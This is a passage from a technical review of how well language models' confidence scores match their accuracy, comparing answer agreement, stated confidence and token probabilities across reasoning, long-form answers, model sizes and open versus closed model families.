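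A value of 0.60 is far too low if the system collects 50 responses and shows the user the most common one, but it would be exactly right if the system showed one of them at random, because 30 of the 50 are correct. Researchers who call a reasoning model underconfident should therefore specify which of these answers they scored.

The winner's curse can't explain the underconfidence, because it raises confidence (by about six points with 50 responses and two equally likely answers). It could slightly affect the short-answer results, where a small upward bias might hide some underconfidence or look like overconfidence.

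Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the easier maths set and overconfident on the harder one. This resembles the usual effect of difficulty on confidence, although two datasets aren't enough to be sure. Higher accuracy can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence even if confidence scores stay the same. On the SALT tasks, Amit and colleagues found that reasoning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) mainly by raising accuracy.

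Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small set of added weights to give the final answer immediately, in the same proportions as in the model's own 50 responses. For worked solutions, this meant predicting the final answer without writing out the reasoning. They then measured how far these predictions were from the actual distribution of answers.

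With three response styles on GSM8K, this gave 15 cases. Calibration was poor wherever the prediction was poor, which was in all the reasoning cases and in the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The full-sentence case is the most interesting because the theory held there even though the model did no reasoning. But 15 cases from one model family is a small sample, and most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and everything else, which would also fit any other theory in which reasoning harms calibration.

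### Many claims in one text

These results don't carry over to biographies, which have no single final answer to group by meaning. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* provides the best evidence on texts with many claims. It tested seven instruction-tuned models on biographies of 500 people, 1,140 questions from LongFact and 7,917 subjects from WildHallu, a set drawn from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

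ECE was usually higher over separate claims than over whole answers, as it was for Llama 3 8B above. The paper gives both figures for three models, three datasets and five confidence scores, and claims had the higher ECE in 41 of the 45 combinations. The largest gaps were much wider than Llama's. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B whether each claim in its biographies was true, with the topic in the prompt, ECE was 0.248 over claims and 0.083 over whole answers. A developer who saw only the whole-answer figure might think the scores were good enough to mark individual sentences as reliable.

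Asking for one judgement of the whole text gave poor calibration. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, a single P(True) score had an ECE of 0.451, while averaging the share of extra answers that supported each claim gave 0.056. Part of this difference arises because each biography was graded by the share of its claims that were true. A model that replies "False" to a biography that is 90% true has arguably answered correctly, but its low P(True) score counts as a calibration error.

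The paper also divided each answer into five consecutive parts. When the models judged their own claims, their average confidence fell as the text went on. The share of extra answers that supported a claim was lowest in the middle, perhaps because biographies tend to open and close with general statements, such as that the person is famous, which most of the extra answers repeat. Earlier work with token probabilities had found the opposite trend, with confidence rising through long outputs. Token probabilities depend on all the text so far, so they can rise simply because the earlier text makes the later text more predictable. These trends alone don't show whether calibration changes through a text, because accuracy may change too.

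Averaging over a whole answer hides calibration errors in its individual claims, so a higher ECE over claims does not mean that models are worse calibrated in long texts than in short answers. To test the effect of length fairly, researchers would need to ask models for the same facts in both forms.

### The same facts in short and long answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, built such a test from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The test covers people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each film, for example, has one request for a paragraph that includes facts such as its director, running time and awards, and a separate short question about each of those facts. The test has about 4,000 long requests and more than 20,000 short questions, all with reference answers. Because the long request lists the facts to include, a model can't improve its results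 by writing about easier ones.

Yang and colleagues told ten models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. They were looking for phrases such as "it is unclear whether", so each fact was either hedged or stated flatly, and they didn't calculate ECE. To find out what a model knew, they asked each short question five times. They counted the fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong and as known otherwise. These are the averages over the ten models:

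| | In a paragraph | In short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of facts stated without a hedge | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Known facts stated correctly | 86.0% | 92.7% |
| Unknown facts hedged | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Hedges that were on unknown facts | 35.1% | 18.7% |

The models almost never hedged facts they didn't know, in either short answers or paragraphs. GPT-4 had the highest rate in paragraphs, at only 6%. For nine of the ten models, unhedged statements were less accurate in paragraphs than in short answers to the same questions. The average difference is about five percentage points, which is small compared with the overconfidence in the short answers, where nearly 29% of unhedged statements were wrong.

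Hedges in paragraphs were more likely to be on facts the model didn't know, but both figures in the last row are probably too low. This is because the test would count a hedge as a mistake even if the model got the fact right only once in five tries, which is a good reason to hedge. The test also used the short questions to measure what the model knew, which may favour short answers in the second row of the table.

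Hedging depended on the form of the question as well as on the fact. Llama 3 8B stated 91.8% of the facts flatly in both forms and hedged only 0.1% in both, so when it hedged a fact in one form, it almost always stated it flatly in the other. A model that expresses doubt in reply to a direct question may therefore not express it in a paragraph. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may hedge more often.

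### 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions

Neither of these studies tested long reasoning. The largest test of it is by Müller and colleagues, first released in February 2026 as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. The study covers up to 20 open-weight models, but the half on complete answers uses 12, with seven ordinary instruction-tuned models, five reasoning models and no base models.

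They took 250 questions from each of eight datasets. Five are multiple-choice, ranging from easy school science to GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The other three, including GSM8K, have numerical answers. For multiple choice, they put each of the four options in a separate prompt and had the model reason about whether that option was correct. They drew ten responses to every prompt, 685,000 in total. These responses cover only 2,000 different questions, and 595,000 of them are each a verdict on one multiple-choice option.

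The reasoning models gave much longer answers, averaging 4,194 tokens on GPQA compared with 1,123 for the instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues applied four confidence methods to the same responses, and only answer agreement worked well. Stated confidence, P(True) and claim-conditioned probability, which multiplies token-level scores, all did badly.

Claim-conditioned probability has weaknesses besides length. It uses a second model to judge whether the alternatives to each token would change the meaning of the text, and one wrong judgement can ruin the score of a whole answer. Common words such as "the" also affect the product of the token scores, although they carry no information about the facts.

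For answer agreement, each response gets its own score, the share of the ten responses that give the same answer, so one that matches no other gets 0.10. (The paper's formula leaves out the response being scored and divides by nine, but its list of possible scores and its description of the software fit the simpler version.)

### Does reasoning break calibration or not?

Müller and colleagues conclude that agreement stays well calibrated through long reasoning, and say that this extends the work of Nakkiran and colleagues to harder problems. But Nakkiran's group found that reasoning disrupted calibration in base models, and in instruction-tuned models on the maths datasets. Both groups tested instruction-tuned models with reasoning on GSM8K, so the difference in their findings needs an explanation.

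Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from what each group measured. Nakkiran's group used SmoothECE, which gets worse when confidence is too high or too low. In the later study, Müller and colleagues used a correlation as their main summary. For each model and dataset, they sorted the responses into bins and calculated how closely accuracy followed confidence from bin to bin. A correlation of 1 only means that the points lie on a rising straight line, which need not be the diagonal where accuracy equals confidence. If answers with confidences of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 are right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the correlation is 1 even though every confidence score is 40 points too high. The correlation also gives every non-empty bin the same weight, so a bin with five responses counts as much as one with 5,000.

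The underconfidence that Nakkiran's group found on GSM8K would hardly affect such a correlation, because accuracy can rise steadily with agreement even if it is always higher than agreement.

Scoring each response separately also changes the measured expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose that six of ten responses to every problem give the right number and the other four give four different wrong ones. If a tester scores only the most common answer, as Nakkiran's group did, confidence is 0.60, accuracy is 100% and ECE is 0.40. If the tester scores every response, the right ones get a confidence of 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.10, and ECE falls to 0.28. The model is the same and is underconfident by either measure, but scoring every response also shows that its confidence separates right responses from wrong ones, so a plot of accuracy against confidence will slope upwards.

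With yes-or-no verdicts, accuracy is almost guaranteed to rise with confidence. When eight of ten responses reject an option and two accept it, the eight get a confidence score of 0.80 and the two get 0.20. Suppose the majority is right in 95% of such cases. Responses scored 0.80 are then right 95% of the time, and those scored 0.20 are right 5% of the time. Both scores are off by 15 points, yet accuracy rises steeply with confidence. The same will happen at any split as long as the majority is right more often than not. It usually should be, since three of the four options are wrong and a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. Most of the 685,000 responses are yes-or-no verdicts.

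Besides the correlation, Müller and colleagues support their conclusion with a reliability diagram for each model and dataset, and they read these diagrams as showing good alignment for agreement. They also plot ECE for each method, but the text gives no values, so it is hard to say how large the remaining errors are. They rightly warn against relying only on ECE, but a high correlation doesn't prove that the confidence scores are right either.

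On this evidence, agreement is a good way to rank long answers that end in something checkable, and clearly better than the other three methods. It is less certain that an agreement of 0.70 means a 70% chance of being right. Agreement may understate the chance that the most common answer is right on easy maths, and it can greatly overstate that chance on very hard questions, as Wang and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer who wants to use agreement as a probability should first check it against a few hundred marked answers of the same kind. For the 12 models in the later study, anyone can start with the confidence scores Müller and colleagues released and calculate ECE separately for the numerical answers and the yes-or-no verdicts.

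## Are larger models in a family better calibrated?

Developers often release a family of models with the same design and similar training but different sizes. Comparing models within a family is the simplest way to test whether size itself affects calibration, because models from different developers also differ in their data and training methods.

### The first comparison, on multiple-choice questions

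Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models that were unusually well suited to this comparison because they shared a training setup and had each trained on 850 billion tokens. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size in almost all cases. ECE also fell with size when the models judged whether a given option was true or false, though even the largest model was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

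The larger models were also more accurate, which might explain their better calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-bench tasks. But this compares easy tasks with hard ones, so it doesn't settle whether larger models are better calibrated only because they get more answers right.

Larger models were also better at judging their own answers in most tests, even though large models' answers were harder for models of every size to judge than small models' answers. The answers that a model rated as more than 50% likely to be true were more accurate than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

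### LLaMA and Llama 2, by answer length

Liu and colleagues noted that their phrase-level results matched this earlier trend, although they used a different score, the length-normalised probability of free text. Averaging the ECE of their tasks at each level, with equal weight for each task, gives these figures:

| Answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
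| Phrases | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| Sentences | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Paragraphs | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.168 | 0.162 |

In the LLaMA family, larger models were better calibrated on phrases but worse on longer answers. In Llama 2, the larger model was better calibrated at all three lengths. The evidence that size stops helping as answers get longer therefore comes from one family, and mostly from its 30B model.

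The 30B model is the weakest part of the evidence. Liu and colleagues ran a quantised version of it, but ran the smaller models unquantised. Quantisation saves memory by storing parameters with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. Any difference between the 30B model and the smaller ones could therefore come from size, quantisation or both.

The 30B model's good average on phrases also depends on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.052, compared with 0.133 for the 13B model. On NaturalQuestions its ECE was 0.169, worse than the 7B model's 0.144. Without TriviaQA, the phrase average would be 0.138 for the 30B model and 0.135 for the 7B model. The TriviaQA result is also odd because, on the half of the answers each model was most confident about, the 30B model was right only 46% of the time, while the 13B model was right 56% of the time.

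The paragraph averages combine opposite trends. As LLaMA models got larger, ECE fell on biographies (0.143, 0.128, 0.105) and rose on encyclopaedia-style descriptions (0.102, 0.124, 0.165). Both tasks require a paragraph about a named subject, so answer length is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama 2's small improvement on paragraphs came entirely from biographies, and its larger model was slightly worse on descriptions and clearly worse on lists.

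The long-answer test sets are also small, with only 713 questions in the two sentence tasks combined. Two models' sentence averages could easily differ by 0.02 by chance, which is more than the total rise of 0.012 from LLaMA 7B to 30B. These data modestly support the claim that larger models are better calibrated on phrases, but they show no reliable trend for longer answers.

### Base models scored by answer agreement

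*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covers many more models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Developers often don't publish how much data and computation they used, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and plotted calibration error against it. They found no correlation for base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence. Most models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, so larger models had little room to improve. This fits their theory that calibration depends on how well a model can predict its own answers, and not directly on its size.

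Accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for model size because it also reflects the quality of the training data. The plots also pool several families, so a weak trend within one family might not be visible. When base models reasoned before answering, they were mostly underconfident, and their calibration error was again largely unrelated to accuracy. Error did tend to fall as accuracy approached 100%, but the researchers weren't sure that this pattern was robust.

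This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because answer agreement and label probabilities are different scores. A small model might be well calibrated when it writes freely but poorly calibrated on lettered options. Size may also improve the calibration of label probabilities less than it did in 2022. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The paper is mainly about repairing calibration by blending two versions of a model, but it covers several sizes of both the base and the instruction-tuned models.

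The Gemma 3 base models had an ECE of 0.07 at 1 billion parameters, 0.02 at 4 billion and 12 billion, and 0.04 at 27 billion. Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.06 at 1.5 billion, 0.04 at 3 billion and 0.06 at 7 billion. In both families, ECE fell from the smallest model to the next size up, by much more in Gemma 3, and was slightly higher again in the largest model.

### Entropy calibration: a different notion

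Some research on size and calibration doesn't concern right and wrong answers at all. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether a model is as uncertain about the text it writes as it should be, given how well it predicts human text. They measured the gap between two averages:

$$\text{EntCE} = \Bigl|\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y} \mid X)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(Y \mid X)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss}} \;\Bigr|$$

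Here $X$ is a prompt, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's own continuation, $Y$ is a human one, and $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model gives to each. The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many continuations, and the log loss is high when the model gives human text low probability. Suppose a model's entropy is 3.0 per token when it writes stories, while its log loss on human stories is 2.5. The error is 0.5, and the model is underconfident, meaning that its stories are too random. Text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

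Cao and colleagues measured this error in base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy was generally too high, and the excess grew as the text went on, because each odd token became part of the context for the next.

To measure the effect of size, Cao and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which the error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power *b*. If *b* is 0, size makes no difference. The more negative *b* is, the faster the error falls as models grow.

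| Families | Kind of text | *b*, approximately | Effect of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | Articles and stories | 0 | None |
| Llama 2, Pythia | Code | −0.2 | Error 37% lower |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Articles and stories | −0.13 | Error 26% lower |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Code | −0.35 | Error 55% lower |

On ordinary text, size reduces the error slowly or not at all. The researchers suggest that the newer families do better because their training ended with cleaner and less varied data, but only Pythia's developers have published the details needed to check this.

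They also offer an explanation for the difference between text and code. Imagine a model that writes sensibly until it happens to produce a token it saw only once in training, after which it goes off course. If the frequency of the token at rank *r* is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens *m* as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For the articles and stories, *α* was close to 1, which makes the exponent close to 0, because more data keeps adding new rare words. For code, *α* was about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, near the measured values. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three sets of text are too few to confirm the match.

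Entropy calibration doesn't measure whether claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, so it neither confirms nor refutes Liu and colleagues' finding for paragraphs, although both results suggest that size does little to improve calibration on long text. The entropy results also mostly describe base models. Instruction tuning lowered entropy, leaving some of the largest models with too little, but how this drop changed with model size varied between families.

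### Instruction-tuned models and the accuracy limit

On MMLU-Pro, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models had ECEs of 0.66, 0.64, 0.53 and 0.48, from smallest to largest. Much of this apparent benefit from size comes from the way ECE is calculated.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, so its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, and therefore

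$$\text{ECE} = \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \;\le\; 1 - \text{acc}.$$

An overconfident model with 30% accuracy can have an ECE as high as 0.70, while one with 90% accuracy can't go above 0.10. A more accurate model has less room for error, however poor its confidence scores are. (The limit doesn't apply to underconfident models. One that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0 has an ECE of 0.90.)

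The table shows each model's ECE divided by this limit. It also shows each model's average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | ECE | Limit | ECE as a share of the limit | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.2% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 77% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 91% | 94% |
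| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 89% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.72 | 46% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 79% | 88% |

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, accuracy rose by 34 percentage points and average confidence by 15. The fall in ECE came entirely from higher accuracy, and rising confidence cancelled almost half of that gain. If the 27B model's ECE were at 77% of its limit, like the 1B model's, it would be 0.40 instead of 0.48.

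The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 1.5 billion, but worse calibrated. Its accuracy was 15 points higher and its confidence 27 points higher, so ECE rose from 0.33 to 0.45.

Gemma's results were similar on other tests. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ECE fell from 0.48 at 4 billion parameters to 0.30 at 27 billion, but as a share of the limit it fell only from 95% to 92%. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, ECE fell from 0.64 to 0.59, while its share of the limit rose from 90% to 93%. Nakkiran and colleagues also found, using answer agreement, that calibration error in their overconfident models had little relation to accuracy beyond what the limit imposes.

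Another way to control for accuracy is to keep only the questions on which every model gives the same answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) did this with three sizes of model on MMLU-Pro, leaving 780 questions that all three got right and 656 that all three got wrong, so each model's accuracy was 54.3%. The Brier score still rose with size, which means the larger models' confidence scores were worse on these questions. However, the comparison covers only three models, and according to the paper, this selection probably favours very easy or very hard questions.

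### Stated confidence barely changes with size

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 instruction-tuned models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were quantised, so the large and small models did not differ in compression, unlike those in the LLaMA comparison.

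ECE fell sharply as model size increased. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it went from 0.50 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.02 for the largest, while accuracy rose from 34% to 92%. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.13 as accuracy rose from 22% to 79%.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with model size. In every combination of model and test, the median was between 80% and 100%. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models stated lower confidence. A model whose stated confidence was always 92% would show much the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.58 at 34% accuracy and zero at 92% accuracy.

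Dividing ECE by the accuracy limit would be misleading here. For the model that always gives 92% confidence, ECE would fall from 88% of the limit to zero, even though the model's confidence never changed. Comparing average confidence and accuracy directly is safer.

Larger models were slightly better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Models below 2 billion parameters had an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance, and the best results among the largest models were between 0.63 and 0.66. Gemma 3 12B was right on 89% of the ARC-Challenge questions and had an ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence looked reasonable on average but gave almost no help in finding the 11% of answers that were wrong.

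### Where size helps

Whether a larger model is better calibrated depends on the score, the answer and the stage of training.

| Confidence score | Answer | Training stage | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or option probability | One option | Base | Better in the 2022 models; little change in Gemma 3 from 4B or in Qwen2.5 |
| Length-normalised probability | Phrase | Base | Probably slightly better |
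| Length-normalised probability | Sentence or paragraph | Base | No consistent trend |
| Answer agreement | Phrase or sentence | Base | No clear effect; most small models are already well calibrated |
| Label or option probability | One option | Instruction-tuned | ECE falls in Gemma 3 and rises in Qwen2.5; confidence rises in both |
| Stated confidence | One option | Instruction-tuned | ECE falls because accuracy rises; confidence stays about the same |

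None of these studies tested a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so extending the table to the largest current models would be a guess. The instruction-tuned results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether size helps an assistant judge the claims in a biography.

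## Comparing model families, open and closed

The second finding from 2023, that GPT-family models are better calibrated than the LLaMA and Llama 2 models, comes from models of very different sizes. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, is close enough in size to LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B for a fairer test. These are the average expected calibration errors (ECE) from Liu and colleagues' results, with equal weight for each task:

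| Answers | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J 6B | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.126 |
| Sentences | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| Paragraphs | No result | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.168 |

Of the three models of similar size, GPT-J was the best calibrated on phrases and sentences and the worst on paragraphs. Much of this reversal comes from the lists in QAMPARI, where GPT-J had an ECE of 0.372, compared with 0.257 for LLaMA 7B and 0.290 for Llama 2 7B. Without the lists, the paragraph averages would be 0.131 for GPT-J, 0.123 for LLaMA 7B and 0.107 for Llama 2 7B. GPT-J would still be the worst, but the two remaining tasks together have only 283 test items, so its gap with LLaMA 7B could easily be chance.

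### A low error from being nearly always wrong

GPT-2 XL had an ECE of only 0.045 on NaturalQuestions, but it got just 6.2% right even among the half of its answers it was most confident about. If the other half was no more accurate, its overall accuracy was between 3.1% and 6.2%.

If every GPT-2 XL answer were given a confidence of 0, the ECE and the Brier score would both equal the model's accuracy, which was between 0.031 and 0.062. With the model's own token probabilities, the ECE was 0.045 and the Brier score was 0.055. Those probabilities were therefore about as well calibrated as a constant confidence of 0.

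SciQ is better evidence of GPT-2 XL's calibration. The more confident half of GPT-2 XL's answers was 25.8% correct, so giving every answer zero confidence would produce an ECE between 0.129 and 0.258. The model's actual ECE was 0.059, so its confidence was close to its low accuracy.

GPT-J's advantage also depends on how often it was wrong. The table shows each model's accuracy on the half of its answers with the highest confidence, followed by its ECE over all answers.

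| Task | GPT-J 6B | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.6%, 0.059 | 35.8%, 0.144 | 28.8%, 0.171 |
| TriviaQA | 27.0%, 0.068 | 47.4%, 0.137 | 50.0%, 0.112 |
| SciQ | 62.0%, 0.133 | 75.6%, 0.126 | 76.4%, 0.094 |
| BioGen | 22.8%, 0.159 | 22.0%, 0.143 | 34.7%, 0.169 |

GPT-J had a much lower ECE on the first two tasks, where it was right only about half as often as the other two models. On SciQ, the short-answer task where its accuracy came closest to theirs, it was the worst calibrated of the three. On biographies, GPT-J and LLaMA 7B were about equally accurate, and LLaMA 7B had a slightly lower ECE.

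Liu and colleagues explain the GPT models' results by saying that the models were seldom overconfident, especially on wrong answers. That fits the short answers but not the lists. The more confident half of GPT-J's list items was only 11.5% correct, so an ECE of 0.372 implies an average confidence between 40% and 50%. Low accuracy produces a low ECE only if confidence is low too. The 2023 claim is therefore true of the ECE figures for short answers, but it is poor evidence that GPT-2 XL's and GPT-J's confidence was a better guide to which answers were correct.

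### Current open-weight families

In the first half of their study, Müller and colleagues used label probabilities to compare newer model families from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from four sets by replying with one letter.

Most of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether the question was easy or hard, but Mistral's did not. ECE was higher on grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science than on MMLU, which mostly tests recall.

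The reasoning models, which work through the question before giving the answer letter, fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave the final letter a probability close to 1. DeepSeek's R1 models and Qwen3 produced considerably longer reasoning, which considered several options and included doubts about them. Their final probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models, or better.

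This grouping applies only to label probabilities. In the second half of the study, agreement between repeated answers worked well across all the families. The gpt-oss models were among the worst on label probabilities, but their stated confidence was the most useful on the hardest science questions, though only slightly. Ranking developers by a different confidence score can therefore change the order completely.

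The models also do not group neatly by company. Mistral's ordinary assistants kept their probabilities spread out, but its reasoning model did not, so the cause of the difference is not shared by all Mistral models.

### What might explain the differences

Müller and colleagues think the most likely explanation is how each company trains its models after pretraining, including the examples of reasoning it uses and the behaviour it rewards. They stress that this is a hypothesis, because they observed only finished models and the companies don't publish the details of their training.

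The two DeepSeek models offer some support for it. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, and both ended up with the same pattern. Since the two started from different pretrained models, the fine-tuning is a more likely cause than the original training text. But two models are not many, and a proper test would fine-tune the same starting model on two kinds of reasoning, one that explores alternatives and one that doesn't.

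Differences in accuracy don't fully explain the differences in calibration between model families. In the MMLU-Pro results of Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B were almost equally accurate, but Gemma's ECE was about twice as high. Both base versions were well calibrated, so nearly all of the gap arose after pretraining. The Gemma model's larger size may account for part of the gap, which was smaller between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

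Another possible cause, which researchers have partly tested, is prompt fit, or how well a model follows the tester's format. Müller and colleagues compared four versions of their prompt, each with three solved examples, to find the one that led models to put the most probability on the answer letters. Even so, the base version of Gemma 3 27B had no answer letter among its 20 most likely next tokens, so they had to exclude it. A model that barely follows the format may stay in a study and get a poor ECE for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Kim and Kang's experiment shows that this effect can be large, since the same answers had very different scores after different prompts.

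None of these studies isolates the effect of the pretraining data. GPT-J and LLaMA 7B were trained on different text, but they also differ in design, amount of training and accuracy. To separate these effects, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, which is expensive.

### Five commercial models on three question sets

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most useful comparison of closed models. They tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure people, places and works. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence and of the held-out version of answer agreement.

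| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| | Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
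| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| | Mistral Large | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.8% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 40.9% | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| | Mistral Large | 38.9% | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Claude had the lowest ECE for stated confidence on all three datasets. When agreement was used as the confidence measure, Gemini had the lowest ECE on SimpleQA, Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.4 on PopQA, where Claude came fourth. Agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The exceptions were Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA, where the difference was about 0.001.

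Claude's results on SimpleQA show how the two scores can differ. It often repeated the same wrong answer, so agreement averaged about 83% while accuracy was 48%. Its average stated confidence, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, was 69%, which is closer to its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues argue that Claude's stated confidence was close to its accuracy only by coincidence, and the results on the harder set support them. From SimpleQA to Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points and its average agreement by about 18, but its average stated confidence fell by only about 2. Claude seems to state lower confidence than the other models in general, but not to lower it much further when the questions become far too hard. The lower figures are still an advantage for a user who would otherwise see 85% or 95%.

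Gemini's ECE of 0.38 on SimpleQA was the second lowest of the five, but it was close to the highest possible for an overconfident model with 60.9% accuracy, which is about 0.39. Its average stated confidence must have been close to 99%.

These figures are a weak basis for ranking the companies. The Gemini model is from Google's small and cheap Flash-Lite line, and the Grok model was the version without reasoning, so neither represents its company's best. Claude's results cover only 499 PopQA questions, against about 2,000 for each of the others, and 1,486 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, against at least 2,005. The missing questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. Wang and colleagues also counted any reply without a readable confidence figure as 100% confident, which makes a model that doesn't follow the requested format look overconfident.

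It is much clearer that the models err toward overconfidence. Hu and colleagues note that in the original SimpleQA study, every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy. The five models from 2026 were still far too confident on these questions.

### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has the main public leaderboard that reports calibration. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created the test, and its final version has 2,500 questions. Each model answers each question and states its confidence. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points, so its figures are not directly comparable with the ECEs above.

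A Wikipedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces these results from 18 February 2026:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | Closed | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | Open | 8.3% | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 5.7% | 83 |
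| Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 4.5% | 77 |
| Nova Pro | Closed | 4.4% | 80 |

The closed models at the top have lower calibration errors than the open ones, but they are also more accurate. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison for Kimi K2.5 because their accuracies are almost the same. The University of Sydney (2026) gives GPT-5's accuracy as 25.3%, which matches a leaderboard entry with a calibration error of 50. The error for Kimi K2.5, the open model, was 17 points higher. Among the three models with accuracies of 4% to 6%, the open one was only slightly worse calibrated than the two closed ones. One clear gap between two models isn't enough to show that open models in general are worse calibrated.

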